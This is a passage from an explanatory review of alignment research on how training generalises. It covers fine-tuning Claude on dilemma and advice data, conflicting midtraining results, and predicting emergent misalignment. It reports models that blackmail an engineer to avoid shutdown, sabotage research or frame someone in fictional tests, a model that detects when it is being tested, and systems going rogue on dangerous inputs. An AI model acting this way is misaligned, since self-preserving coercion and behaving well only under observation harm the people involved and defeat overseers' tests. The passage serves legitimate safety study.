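More recent evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that language models sometimes behave very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the rate of such behaviour over three tests, which offered a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

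| Extra training data | Tokens | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset contained about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but it made little difference. Adding the assistant's reasons helped much more. The advice dataset was much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. It still worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size.

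The last two datasets in the table produced about the same test score, but a separate set of automated audits, covering a wider range of misbehaviour, showed which was better. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

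If a model has not been trained on dilemmas like those in a test, a good score is some evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas can raise the score by teaching the model about those dilemmas alone, and the score then loses most of its value as evidence. Validation data should therefore differ from the training data at least as much as the cases the model will be used on do.

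It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the reasons. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%, so the quality of the reasons mattered a lot. But the model trained on the 85-million-token dataset did worse in the audits even though that dataset also contained reasons. Reasons alone therefore don't explain the difference, and the unfamiliar setting of the advice probably mattered too.

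In later work, Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's ordinary training to select good examples for the first dataset. The results were worse than with a language model that only checked whether the assistant had resisted. They think the reward model was a poor measure of behaviour in this setting, which differed from the chats that made up most of Claude's safety training at the time.

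### How far alignment training carries

Lindsey (2026), however, writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that generalised best, while Lindsey describes what often happens.

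Findings also conflict on the effect of training with documents instead of example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in settings close to the documents. This effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agents. On those tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI and models trained on documents about misaligned AI had similar scores. The two groups used different models, documents and later training, so any of these could explain the disagreement.

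Such mixed results may arise partly because the examples do not determine a single set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment fine-tuning, but the models adopted different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had trained on earlier. Nobody could have predicted from the fine-tuning examples alone which values each model would apply to a new case.

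When people can recognise a failure, they can at least test a remedy on cases that differ to varying degrees from the data used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents worked to improve scores on public benchmarks, so the gains might not have extended beyond those benchmarks. However, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in conversational audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks can measure them. They contrast these problems with tasks that are hard to supervise, where human judges might miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

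Even a varied set of tests can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but it had detected when it was being tested. Good behaviour that depends on detecting a test may disappear in use. More tests that the model can detect would not reveal this problem, however many topics they covered.

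Some situations are also too dangerous to use as tests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. A developer who tested a system on real dangerous inputs would take the risk that the test is meant to rule out. His plan starts by ensuring that the system follows instructions on safe inputs, and this good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous ones. People might easily recognise a failure on a dangerous input, but only after it had done harm.

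### Asking a model how it will generalise

Developers could run fewer experiments if a model could predict how training would change it. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to teach models to make such predictions. They began with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly more widely.

They used 100 sets of slightly harmful advice, each on a topic such as careers or finance. For a pair of topics, the procedure had three steps:

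1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on bad career advice and record its answers to questions about finance.
2. Show the original model a few examples of the career advice in its prompt, and ask it the same finance questions.
3. Train the original model to give the answers that the fine-tuned copy gave.

The researchers used pairs from 50 of the topics for this training and the other 50 for testing. A language model rated how harmful the predicted and actual answers were, and the researchers compared the ratings. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the trained predictions were closer to the actual ratings than those of an untrained model shown the same examples. They were also closer than a baseline that used fine-tuned models' typical answers to each topic's questions, but not the topic a particular model had trained on. With a model of half a billion parameters, the baseline was more accurate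 than the trained predictions. The choice of training topic hardly affected this smaller model's answers, so there was little for the method to predict.

A person who had seen a few examples could also have guessed that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice. The researchers therefore tried unrelated preferences and beliefs, using a model with 14 billion parameters. The predictions again did well, but the links were still fairly easy to guess. For example, one went from wanting to be an artist to handling stress with creative activities.

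The trained predictor failed on a stranger case. After fine-tuning on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Russia, a model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressive one. The predictor answered Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers could not produce any truly unpredictable generalisation in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they could not test whether the method would anticipate it.

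A better version could warn developers, before training, that their data would make a model blackmail people, since anyone can recognise blackmail in the predicted answer. It would help much less with questions whose answers nobody can check. Even a perfect prediction would only show what the model would say, which developers could also find out by training the model and asking it, and they still couldn't tell whether the answer was right.
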